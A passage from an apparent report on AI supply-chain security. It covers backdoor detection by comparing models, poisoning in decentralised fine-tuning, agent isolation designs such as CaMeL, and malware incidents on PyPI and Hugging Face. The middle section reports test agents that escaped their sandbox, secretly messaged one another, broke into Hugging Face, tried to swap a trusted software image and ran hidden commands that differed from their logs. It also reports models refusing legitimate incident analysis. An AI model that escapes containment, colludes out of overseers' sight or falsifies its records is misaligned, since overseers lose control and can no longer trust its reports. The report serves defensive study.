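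The gain may be smaller when one model checks another in a high-stakes system. For example, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* that a vote among five programs written by language models raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%. That was less than half the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% of it when one model wrote all five.

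Choosing models from different families doesn't solve the problem either. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two models accept the same false statement. They trained probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but hardly changed the rate of shared mistakes, which was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, the rate was slightly higher across families. The lower correlation made little difference because the rate of shared mistakes depended more on each model's own accuracy.

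Buyers can measure part of this overlap without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a statement and its opposite, for example that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. If both models accept both statements, they must share a mistake. The contractor could do the same by asking two assistants separately whether a report is urgent and whether it is routine. The method misses cases where both models consistently choose the wrong side, as an assistant with the bridge backdoor would.

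### Comparing answers to catch a backdoor

A second supplier therefore protects against ordinary errors less than buyers might hope. A backdoor is different because somebody planted it. If an attacker tampered with only one supplier's model, the other won't have the backdoor, and the two will disagree when the backdoor causes one to label a collapsed bridge "routine". The faulty program with 10,469 failures in Ron and colleagues' experiment was similarly easy to outvote, because the other programs did not share its faults.

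Two models are enough if a person, rather than a vote, resolves disagreements. Knight and Leveson mention that Swedish State Railways ran two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red whenever their results differed. The military network could similarly send a report to the duty officer if either assistant labelled it "urgent".

Suppose each assistant mislabels 5% of ordinary reports and half of its mistakes are shared. They will disagree on 50 of every 1,000 reports. A report with the bridge trigger would be among the disagreements the officer reviews, and the officer would see that it was an emergency without knowing about the backdoor. To discover the backdoor, somebody would have to notice that an unusual number of the disagreements mentioned a "seasonal bridge inspection", and there would be no such pattern if an attacker used the trigger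 only once.

Few experiments have tested cross-checking on language models with backdoors. Ghitu and Wicker's vote of 20 models is one of them. Another is Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, who compared two models while they were writing. A suspect model proposes a few tokens at a time, and a weaker reference model calculates how likely it would have been to write each of them. The suspicion score of a token $x$ is

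$$s = \frac{P_{\text{suspect}}(x)}{P_{\text{reference}}(x)}.$$

If $s$ is 20 or more, the program discards the token and uses the reference model's choice instead.

Li and colleagues tried this on five backdoors in models with seven billion parameters. The backdoors made the models, for example, favour a brand or insert the attacker's code. The comparison reduced the attacks' success rates from between 20% and 77% to between 0% and 3%. On ordinary requests, the program replaced fewer than 5% of tokens and the quality of the answers hardly changed. Generating answers took about 30% longer on average. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) describes a later test on Llama 2, in which the same defence reduced the success rate of three other attacks to zero.

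The results are strong, but the method might not catch the bridge backdoor. A probability can't exceed 1, so the score can reach the threshold of 20 only if the reference model gives the token a probability of 5% or less. If the backdoored assistant gives "routine" a probability of 98% and the reference model gives it 10%, the score is 9.8 and the method leaves the wrong label in place. The contractor could lower the threshold, but the weaker model's output would then replace the better model's more often.

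The reference model also has to use the same tokeniser, and models with the same tokeniser often come from the same family, where a shared backdoor is most likely. Li and colleagues allow the reference model to have its own backdoor, as long as a different attacker planted it. The method needs token probabilities, which a supplier that rents out its model may not provide. *CROW* (2024), a paper on a competing defence, points out that the comparison leaves the suspect model's weights unchanged. The backdoor therefore works again if somebody switches the comparison off.

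None of these experiments checked one commercial supplier's model against another's. Whether doing so would expose a real backdoor depends on how separate the models are, and suppliers' names are a poor guide to that. The Colombian law test included Meta's Llama 3.3 and NVIDIA's Llama 3.3 Nemotron, which is an adaptation of Meta's model. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related.

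A backdoor could also reach unrelated models through their training data. Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant one, so models from several developers who collected the same web pages might all learn the same trigger. Suppliers that train on another model's answers run a similar risk, since preferences passed between model families in the Phantom Transfer experiments.

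### Poison from one participant

When several sites train a model together, an attacker can get in through any of them. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied organisations that fine-tune a language model without a central coordinator. In each round, every participant sends its neighbours an adapter, a small set of trained weights added to the main model, and combines the ones it receives. A single malicious participant poisoned its adapter so that the model would refuse any request containing a secret trigger. The backdoor spread to neighbours that had never trained on a poisoned example, and worked in their models between 48% and 63% of the time on average.

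If three bases shared adapters in this way and one of them held the planted bridge reports, the other two could also acquire the backdoor, even though their own archives were clean and every hash and signature on their data passed verification.

Biswas and colleagues also tested a defence called CHORUS, which cut the average attack success rate to at most 2.2%. CHORUS compares how the adapters behave, using the receiver's own adapter as the trusted reference, whereas Krum compares the numbers in the updates. The result was within 0.6 percentage points of that of a defence given the identities of the malicious participants in advance. This is much better than Krum's guarantee would suggest, though CHORUS would presumably work poorly if the receiver's own adapter already had the backdoor.

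*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) covers another way of dividing the work, in which each participant runs a few consecutive layers of one large model. The attacker controlled one of the middle sets of layers and had neither the whole model nor the dataset, but could still plant a backdoor. A trigger word cut the share of aligned answers from 80% to 6%. After further safety training on the finished model, the attack still succeeded in 60% of cases. Inspecting the training data would not have revealed the backdoor, because the attacker did not alter the data.

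### Agents that join other agents

Models that work together can also influence each other after training. Tieman and Markou cite the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents collaborated on harmful activity that none of their operators had approved. The agents rarely refused, and Tieman and Markou argue that nearly identical agents can all fail together.

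Because this was an incident rather than a controlled experiment, it doesn't show how often agents would obey a single malicious agent, or whether agents built on different suppliers' models would have refused. But it is a good reason not to count extra agents as extra checks when they can read each other's messages. If the military network runs two assistants, each should label the original report before it sees the other's answer. Otherwise the assistant with the backdoor could argue that the bridge report is routine, and the other might agree.

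## Experiments on limiting what a model can reach

A buyer who fails to find the bridge backdoor by checking data, scanning weights or comparing models may still be able to limit the damage. Zero-trust designs are meant to do this by restricting an attacker who controls a model to what the model's own permissions allow. Researchers have tested this mainly on AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to send email, make payments or edit files.

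### Permitted actions and correct ones

An access check verifies who is making a request and whether they may make it, but not whether the request is sensible. A backdoored model has valid credentials of its own and can do harm without exceeding its permissions. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose job is to approve invoices. If it approves a false one, the check still passes because the agent is allowed to approve invoices.

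Finer rules narrow the gap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five places to apply least privilege: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs a given tool, the details of each call, the amount of data that comes back, and the permissions an agent passes to a helper. A rule about the details of a call might allow payments only to suppliers already on file. But no such rule can determine whether a report should be labelled "urgent" or "routine". Many agents lack even the coarsest limits. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent typically has access to every tool, including those its task doesn't need.

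Agents can still fail at their tasks when their harmful actions are blocked. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites tests in which safeguards stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), fixed checks raised the share of tasks completed because they blocked changes that would have silently corrupted the records. Such checks can improve results when someone can write a rule against the mistake in advance.

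### CaMeL: a plan that outside data cannot change

Most of the experiments concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that an agent will read. Debenedetti and colleagues published a design called CaMeL in 2025 to stop it. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, it divides the work as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fixes which tools to call and in what order. It never sees the outside data.
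2. A second, quarantined model reads the outside data and extracts or summarises whatever the program needs. It cannot call tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. The policy might, for example, refuse to email private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

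Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise meeting notes and email the summary to a colleague, but the notes contain a hidden instruction to send them to an outsider as well. The plan already consists of reading the notes, summarising them and emailing the colleague, so the instruction cannot add a step, though it could still distort the summary. If the plan takes the colleague's address from the notes, the attacker could also change the address, and then only the policy can stop the email.

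AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for such defences, has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in a simulated office, bank, chat service and travel agency. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) ran it with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Without protection, 31.5% of 629 attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, none did, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 29.9%. Ma and Schmid were comparing CaMeL with their own design, but *AgentSys* (2026), which presents another rival design, also reports that with CaMeL no attacks succeeded and 30.0% of ordinary tasks were completed.

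Much of the loss in task completion occurs because the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, which weaker models do badly. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, it reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The loss therefore seems to shrink as models improve, though it is still large.

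The benefit was also smaller for the strongest models. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the test, and only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. These models may still need CaMeL, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed in advance, and attackers who adapt to a defence have defeated many published filters.

The remaining 0.2% came from text passed between agents. One agent's untrusted data became part of the instructions to the next agent, whose planning model treated it as a genuine request. No attack succeeded once Peters-Gill and colleagues made the agents pass instructions and data separately.

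Alhindi found a similar weakness in a simulated accounts office where each agent had very little access. A note hidden in a supplier's email reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in seven of those the agent changed a supplier's bank details. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read the email with a simple program that extracted only four fields, such as the invoice number and the total. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent. This works for invoices, but nobody can reduce a free-text military report to four fixed fields before deciding whether it is urgent.

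### If the planning model is the attacker

CaMeL treats outside data as untrusted and the planning model as trusted. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which adapts the idea to agents that operate a screen, also relies on a "trusted planner". A supply-chain attack on the planning model breaks this assumption. A supplier that had put a backdoor in the model could make it add a step that copies files to an outsider, and the interpreter would run that step as part of the approved plan.

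Two features of CaMeL would still help if the planning model were compromised. The planning model never sees outside data, so a trigger hidden in an email can't reach it, and the attacker would need one that appears in users' requests or in the tool descriptions. The policy check would also still apply, because the interpreter enforces it independently of the model. But Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with no policies, so their low attack rates depended entirely on the planner producing trustworthy plans and are not evidence of how CaMeL would perform with a compromised planner.

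Other designs make the same assumption or do not address the problem. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing large groups of agents, explicitly assumes that model providers have not planted hidden behaviour. If one had, every agent using that provider's model could fail at once, including those that check the others. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) treats the model as untrusted but excludes supply-chain attacks from its scope.

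### Tests with a hostile agent

A few experiments come closer to the case of a backdoored model, because they assume that the attacker controls the agent itself.

Alhindi ran agents on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs that a program can use only the permissions it holds. The proofs don't cover the configuration the prototype used. On the banking and chat parts of AgentDojo, giving each agent only the functions its task needed cut the success rate of prompt injections from 48% to 7%. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 68% to 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. Alhindi then replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted. With all functions available, the attack succeeded in 248 of 249 cases. With only the necessary functions available, the kernel blocked 181 of those attacks (73%).

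The other 67 attacks used only functions that the task required. In the tests with a real model, about half of the successful attacks used the function for sending money, which the agent needed to pay a bill. Permission to use that function didn't restrict who received the payment. The 73% is a best case, because Alhindi took each agent's permissions from the benchmark's solution to the task. An administrator who sets permissions before knowing the task would probably allow more.

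In SecureClaw, Ma and Schmid's design, the agent proposes an action, a policy engine approves that exact request, and a separate program carries it out, so changing the recipient after approval makes the approval invalid. Ma and Schmid wrote 25 hostile requests, such as forged approvals and reused old ones. The system refused all of them and accepted four legitimate requests. On AgentDojo, four of 629 prompt injections succeeded. In each case, the policy allowed the action, but the agent applied it to the wrong person or object.

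In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the agent write its actions as code, and before the code runs, a compiler rejects it if it could leak secret data. They ran 131 trials on each of two models, some with hidden instructions and some in which the user asked for the secrets directly. Nothing leaked in any protected trial. Without the protection, secrets leaked in 1.5% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.4% of those with MiniMax M2.5. A buyer worried about backdoors needs a guarantee like this one, which doesn't depend on the agent being trustworthy.

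However, a model still has to read the secret documents. Odersky and colleagues give that work to a separate local model, which they trust. The report-flagging assistant would be in the same position as that local model, since its whole job is reading secret reports. Odersky and colleagues also say that they don't aim for correct output and that the agent "may still produce wrong results".

These limits are only as strong as the software and hardware that enforce them. Alhindi recalls that OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 through a flaw in the program that was the environment's only connection to the outside. Confidential computing can protect such software from the owner of a rented machine, but attacks that need physical access to the hardware have weakened this defence.

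### Zero-trust runtimes for agents

Many proposals go further than these prototypes. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, survey the supply chains of agents, which pick up new data and tools while they run. They call for a "zero-trust runtime" with three main parts but report no experiments on it. The tests above cover some of what it would need:

| Part | What already exists | What is still a proposal |
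|---|---|---|
| A registry of tools with cryptographic proof of identity | Fixed permissions for each function, which Alhindi tested | A registry that always matches a request to the right verified tool |
| Marks that follow untrusted data through the agent | CaMeL's tracking of values in a program, which several groups have tested | Marks that survive a model's own reasoning and paraphrasing |
| A supervisor model that checks each tool call | Early systems, which the same hidden instructions may fool | A supervisor isolated well enough to resist them |

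Yang and colleagues point out that a weakness of supervisor models is that they have to read the same contaminated text as the agent to judge a tool call. They also note that an agent under an attacker's influence can do harm with a genuine, signed tool. Their threat model excludes attackers who have altered the model's weights, so they do not propose even the complete runtime as a defence against the bridge backdoor. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* places checkpoints along the whole path from data to running model, but it illustrates this design with a scenario and does not test it.

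### The report that nobody flags

The evidence supports giving the assistant very little access as a defence against some kinds of damage. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* rates the risk highest where one run of a model has both access to secrets and an uncontrolled way to act or send data out. The assistant handles secret reports, so it already has the first of these. A backdoored assistant that can only read and label reports can't email them or alter the files, whatever its trigger.

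The assistant can still label the collapsed bridge "routine". It needs no extra permission to leave a report out, because it must be able to dismiss most reports. CaMeL wouldn't prevent this either, even if the planning model had no backdoor. The planning model would write a program that asks the quarantined model about each report and alerts the duty officer if the answer is "urgent". If the quarantined model is backdoored and answers "routine", the program sends no alert.

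Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, demonstrated that a tampered model can leave marked text out of summaries and reviews while otherwise behaving normally. Russinovich noted that people are unlikely to notice the omission because "nothing to report" is also the usual answer.

There is a theoretical reason why access limits struggle here. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies gates that allow or block an agent's actions before they take effect. Such a gate can enforce a rule perfectly, without obstructing acceptable behaviour, only if every violation becomes final at some definite point. Formally, if $P$ is the set of acceptable sequences of actions, then for every unacceptable sequence $x$ there must be some number $n$ such that no continuation $y$ can repair its first $n$ actions:

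$$\forall x \notin P \;\; \exists n \;\; \forall y: \; x_{\le n}\,y \notin P.$$

"Never send a report outside the network" is a rule of this kind, because one forbidden message breaks it permanently. "Flag every urgent report eventually" is not, because the assistant could still flag the report later, however long it has stayed silent. A deadline would make the failure visible, but the gate would still have no action to block.

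The contractor could turn the rule into a prohibition on labelling urgent reports "routine". A gate could enforce that only if it knew which reports were urgent, which is what the military bought the assistant to determine. In practice the gate would have to consult another model or a person. Ray shows that the information behind that judgement then limits how well any gate can balance missed violations against false alarms. If a second model had the same backdoor, the gate would let the mislabelled report through.

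AI-written summaries can also omit important information without any attacker. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) note in *OmitEHR* that evaluations find missing information to be the most common failure in AI-written summaries of medical records. They trained a separate detector on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. It was better than every alternative they tried, including a language model acting as judge, at picking out the sentences that a summary should cover, and it cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary. The contractor could build a similar detector, but would need to train it only on reports from outside the poisoned archive, because otherwise it might learn to ignore the same bridges.

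The duty officer could also read a random sample of the reports labelled "routine". If an attacker suppressed 35 reports, an officer reading a 2% sample would have a roughly even chance of seeing at least one of them. If the attacker needed to suppress only one report, the officer would miss it 98% of the time.

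## Incidents, audits and surveys of AI supply chains in use

In practice, attackers rarely need to tamper with a model's training. In two of the best-documented cases of 2026, they hid ordinary malware in files that developers download to run a model, and used it to steal passwords and access keys. Existing controls could have stopped both of these artefact-level attacks.

### Malicious files and packages

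Cesarano and Monperrus note that in February 2024 researchers reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that could run malicious code on any machine that loaded them.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a more recent case, which the security company found on 7 May 2026. Somebody had copied the page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word into a repository with the same model name. The instructions in the copy were to run a start-up script, which on Windows computers downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The part of the script that fetched the malware had a name suggesting that it verified checksums.

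The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks somebody almost certainly inflated these numbers, so nobody knows how many real people ran the script. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. The campaign had probably been running for a while, because another account had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script on 24 April.

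A hash check would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker could publish the correct hash of the malicious file. A signature would have helped only if users had required OpenAI's signature, because the attacker could have signed the copy under another name. A registry of approved models would have stopped the attack at any organisation whose staff could load only those models. Quarantine would at least have limited the damage, because an isolated test machine should have no saved passwords to steal.

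The other attack used a genuine project, LiteLLM, a software library that lets a program send requests to models from many suppliers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. Attackers had compromised Trivy and used it to obtain a token that let them publish new versions of LiteLLM. The malware ran when a user installed the package, and sent the user's credentials and sensitive files to the attackers.

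LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports that they were downloaded more than 40,000 times in that period. The security company Trend Micro illustrates the possible damage with a figure of 3.4 million, which is roughly how many times a day people and automated systems download LiteLLM, counting all versions. At that rate, there would be about 95,000 downloads in 40 minutes, so more than half of the downloads in that period were probably of older, safe versions.

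The quick discovery was partly luck, because a bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed, as Trend Micro explains. FutureSearch, which first reported the problem to PyPI, writes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion with junk messages and that the project owner's account closed the discussion as "not planned". FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very probably controlled that account.

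Several controls could have broken this attack:

- LiteLLM's developers used Trivy as a security check before release. A scanner doesn't need permission to publish, so least privilege would have kept the publishing token out of its reach.
- A certificate that expires after one release, like those Sigstore issues for models, would have left no long-lived token to steal.
- Users could have stayed on a version they had already checked. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from a Turkish university, repeats LiteLLM's statement that customers running its official container image were unaffected, because that image specifies exact package versions.

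With the last control, users who stay on an old version also miss security fixes until somebody updates it. Three days after the attack, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) added checksums for the versions its developers had audited. These helped users clean up, but on 24 March a malicious download would have matched PyPI's own record.

The incident also matters for buyers who use several suppliers to avoid depending on one, because they may end up sending every request through the same library. Trend Micro describes LiteLLM as sitting between developers and nearly every major language model. A single malicious release could steal a buyer's access keys for every supplier.

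### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models worked in isolated environments without direct internet access, but they could install software packages through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet and had then broken into Hugging Face.

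OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to leave each other messages in Artifactory. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. They tried to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat, and took part even though they recognised that breaking into Hugging Face was outside their task.

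In its August technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face. They took full control of at least one server, gained administrator access to a connected cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, they also opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to the benchmark. According to Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

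Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and had verified that its published software was clean. The later timeline also reports no effect on hosted models. OpenAI says that the agents modified one private code repository and proposed a change to it, but that nobody merged or released the change.

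This is reassuring about the outcome, but less so about how well the models were protected. Dubach rightly distinguishes between having permission to change files and releasing a changed file, and the agents had that permission. According to OpenAI, the agents found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users on the internet and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. An attacker might have used such accounts to replace the users' models with backdoored versions. A signature made with a key stored elsewhere would have exposed the replacement if the person downloading the model had checked the signature. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how far the intrusion reached, so the conclusion that hosted models are unaltered rests on investigations by the two companies and the specialists they hired.

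The agents also tried an artefact-level attack on OpenAI itself. They got Artifactory to store their own software image under the name of a trusted one, so a computer that requested the trusted image could have received theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any computer ran the agents' image. Requesting the image by its hash instead of its name should have prevented the swap from working.

### What isolation missed

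Each agent had its own environment, but OpenAI had given many of them the same credentials for Artifactory, which doesn't keep its users' activity separate. Zero trust is supposed to remove this kind of standing trust. A separate identity for each agent, with permission only to fetch approved packages, would have made the message board much harder to create. It might not have prevented the escape, because the agents also exploited flaws in Artifactory, which was supposed to enforce those limits.

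OpenAI also had several warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave each other notes in Artifactory, and some use a flaw in it to reach the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff link it to agents using Artifactory as a message board |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the compromised Artifactory system offline after an outage |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with new restrictions |
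| 8 July | Agents create another message board |
| 11 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's machines |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert in June, but on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of agents communicating with each other.

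Some agents also falsified records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agent had secretly run a different command from the one shown in the log. The examples they noticed were small tests, but they couldn't rule out others that were better hidden. An assured pipeline depends on accurate records of every step, so if an AI agent does some of the work, the records need to be kept somewhere the agent cannot reach.

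The break-in was an infrastructure incident, but its cause was partly at the model level. The models did something harmful without an outside attacker or a hidden trigger. Most of the activity came from an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Its training had also overlapped with the period when agents were using the earlier message board, so it may have learned some of this behaviour there. Checking a signature on its weights would not have revealed the problem, because the signature would have been valid.

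### A supplier's refusal during an emergency

The same incident was also a small example of supplier-level risk. Hugging Face needed a language model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

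Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The company finished in hours an analysis that it says would normally take days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left its systems. It now advises other organisations to have a capable model tested and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. This single, self-reported case supports the claim that a second model reduces supplier-level risk, and suggests that the model has to be ready to run beforehand.

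Hugging Face could not tell from its copy of the weights how Z.ai had trained the model. A buyer who switches suppliers becomes independent of the old supplier but also takes on any hidden behaviour the new model has.

### Strange behaviour in DeepSeek's models

Two investigations in 2025 raised this concern about models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. The US government compared them with American models and found, among other weaknesses, that agents built on DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack with malicious instructions. CrowdStrike, a security company, found that a DeepSeek model wrote insecure code more often when the request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China.

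The government's result could have arisen without sabotage, because a developer that spends less effort on teaching a model to resist malicious instructions will produce a model that is easier to hijack. The evaluation measured the models' behaviour, not its cause. The US government also has an interest in how DeepSeek compares with American competitors.

CrowdStrike's finding looks more like a backdoor, because particular words in the request changed the quality of the code, but a developer could produce this pattern by accident. Chinese developers must make their models follow political rules, and training a model to treat certain subjects as undesirable might also worsen its work when those subjects appear. A deliberate backdoor would produce a similar pattern if its designer made it unreliable so that it could be denied.

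Researchers could narrow the possibilities by running the same tests with politically sensitive topics from other countries, or by checking whether the extra flaws are of a type an attacker could use. A consistent difference would show that the words affect the code, but establishing that somebody intended it would take evidence from inside the company, such as training data, instructions to staff or a witness. Repeating the training would not establish intent either, since Cesarano and Monperrus note that trained models can't be reproduced bit for bit. An outsider therefore can't confirm that a set of weights came from the process its developer describes.

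Insecure code is dangerous whether or not somebody planned it, so a buyer can act without knowing the developer's intent. The same code review should catch many of the flaws in either case. Intent matters more when deciding whether to keep the supplier, because a developer that planted one trigger may have planted others.

### What buyers know about their own systems

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) is a study by Plexal, a British innovation company, and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC). It reports that 78% of participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and that 28% had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance.

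These percentages come from a survey of 18 people at 13 organisations, so they represent about 14 and five people. Even if the sample were random, the true value of the first figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 55% and 91%. It was not random, since the respondents answered before a workshop on the subject in September 2025. They worked for organisations such as Microsoft, BAE Systems and Lloyds Banking Group, which probably know more about their suppliers than most buyers do. On the other hand, "limited or partial" could include an organisation that has traced most of its supply chain.

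The study's list of 11 "grey zones", where it is unclear who controls or is responsible for a component, is more useful. It includes outside labelling services, synthetic data, rented models and AI tools that staff use without permission. It also includes federated training, because the decentralised devices are hard to monitor with traditional tools and the quality of their data is hard to assess.

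Plexal and GCSCC recommend AIBOMs but don't report how many of the organisations had one. A complete AIBOM would need information that model publishers often don't provide, as Liu and Tsai found with compressed models. Their result doesn't show how many models are signed, and a count of signatures would be weak evidence of protection without a count of the users who verify them, as the fake Privacy Filter illustrates.

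### Which attacks come to light

No confirmed case of a deliberately backdoored production language model appears to be public. None of the five notable attacks and leaks that Plexal and GCSCC list, from malware at TSMC in 2018 to a compromised login package for AI tools in 2025, is such a case. Their study also includes a case study on backdoors, which describes how an attacker could plant one but does not name a model in which anybody did, although the study introduces its three case studies as ways to analyse "real-world security incidents".

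The way people discovered the other incidents helps to explain the gap:

| Event | Level of risk | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter, 2026 | Artefact | The repository contained a malicious script that anyone could read |
| Malicious LiteLLM versions, 2026 | Artefact | A bug in the malware crashed a machine |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 2026 | Infrastructure, with a partly model-level cause | Monitoring software flagged unusual activity |
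| Models refuse to analyse the attack, 2026 | Supplier | The requests failed |
| Insecure code from DeepSeek, 2025 | Model, intention unknown | Researchers varied the wording of requests |

A well-made backdoor in a model's weights leaves none of the traces that stolen credentials, altered files and unexpected network connections do. Even when it activates, a buyer may see only what looks like an ordinary mistake. Backdoor detectors exist, but they work unevenly and probably miss some designs.

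Harmful material can also go unnoticed in widely used training data. Cesarano and Monperrus note that in December 2023 Stanford researchers identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset that developers had used to train image generators. The dataset has about five billion samples, so this was roughly one in five million. Poisoned examples may be harder to find because, unlike the Stanford researchers, someone searching for them may not know what they look like.

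The absence of reported backdoors in production models is weak evidence that there are none. Suppose attackers had put backdoors in 20 production models, and each had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that none would become public is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. If there were also three file attacks, each with a 90% chance of becoming public, the chance that at least one would become public is 99.9%. These rates are invented, but any large difference between them would make file attacks dominate the public record.

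There are also reasons to think that deliberate backdoors really are rare. An attacker can use stolen passwords immediately, but a backdoor is useful only if the poisoned model reaches the right buyer and the trigger reaches the model. A developer that planted one would risk its business if an employee revealed it. Carlini and colleagues found no sign of earlier attacks in the two web datasets they searched. For now, the record of incidents is good evidence that buyers need to control files and access, but it does not show how often the models themselves have been sabotaged.

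## Case report: the Pentagon's move from one AI supplier to several

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was a large-scale test of supplier-level risk. They disagreed about what the Pentagon could do with Anthropic's model, and the Pentagon then had to replace the model across its classified networks.

Most of the background comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of the two resulting lawsuits, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026 its terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.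 When the two sides discussed a wider deployment in autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses".

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon held that the law already set the limits and that no supplier should have a veto over military operations.

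| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, orders "any lawful use" terms in all its AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
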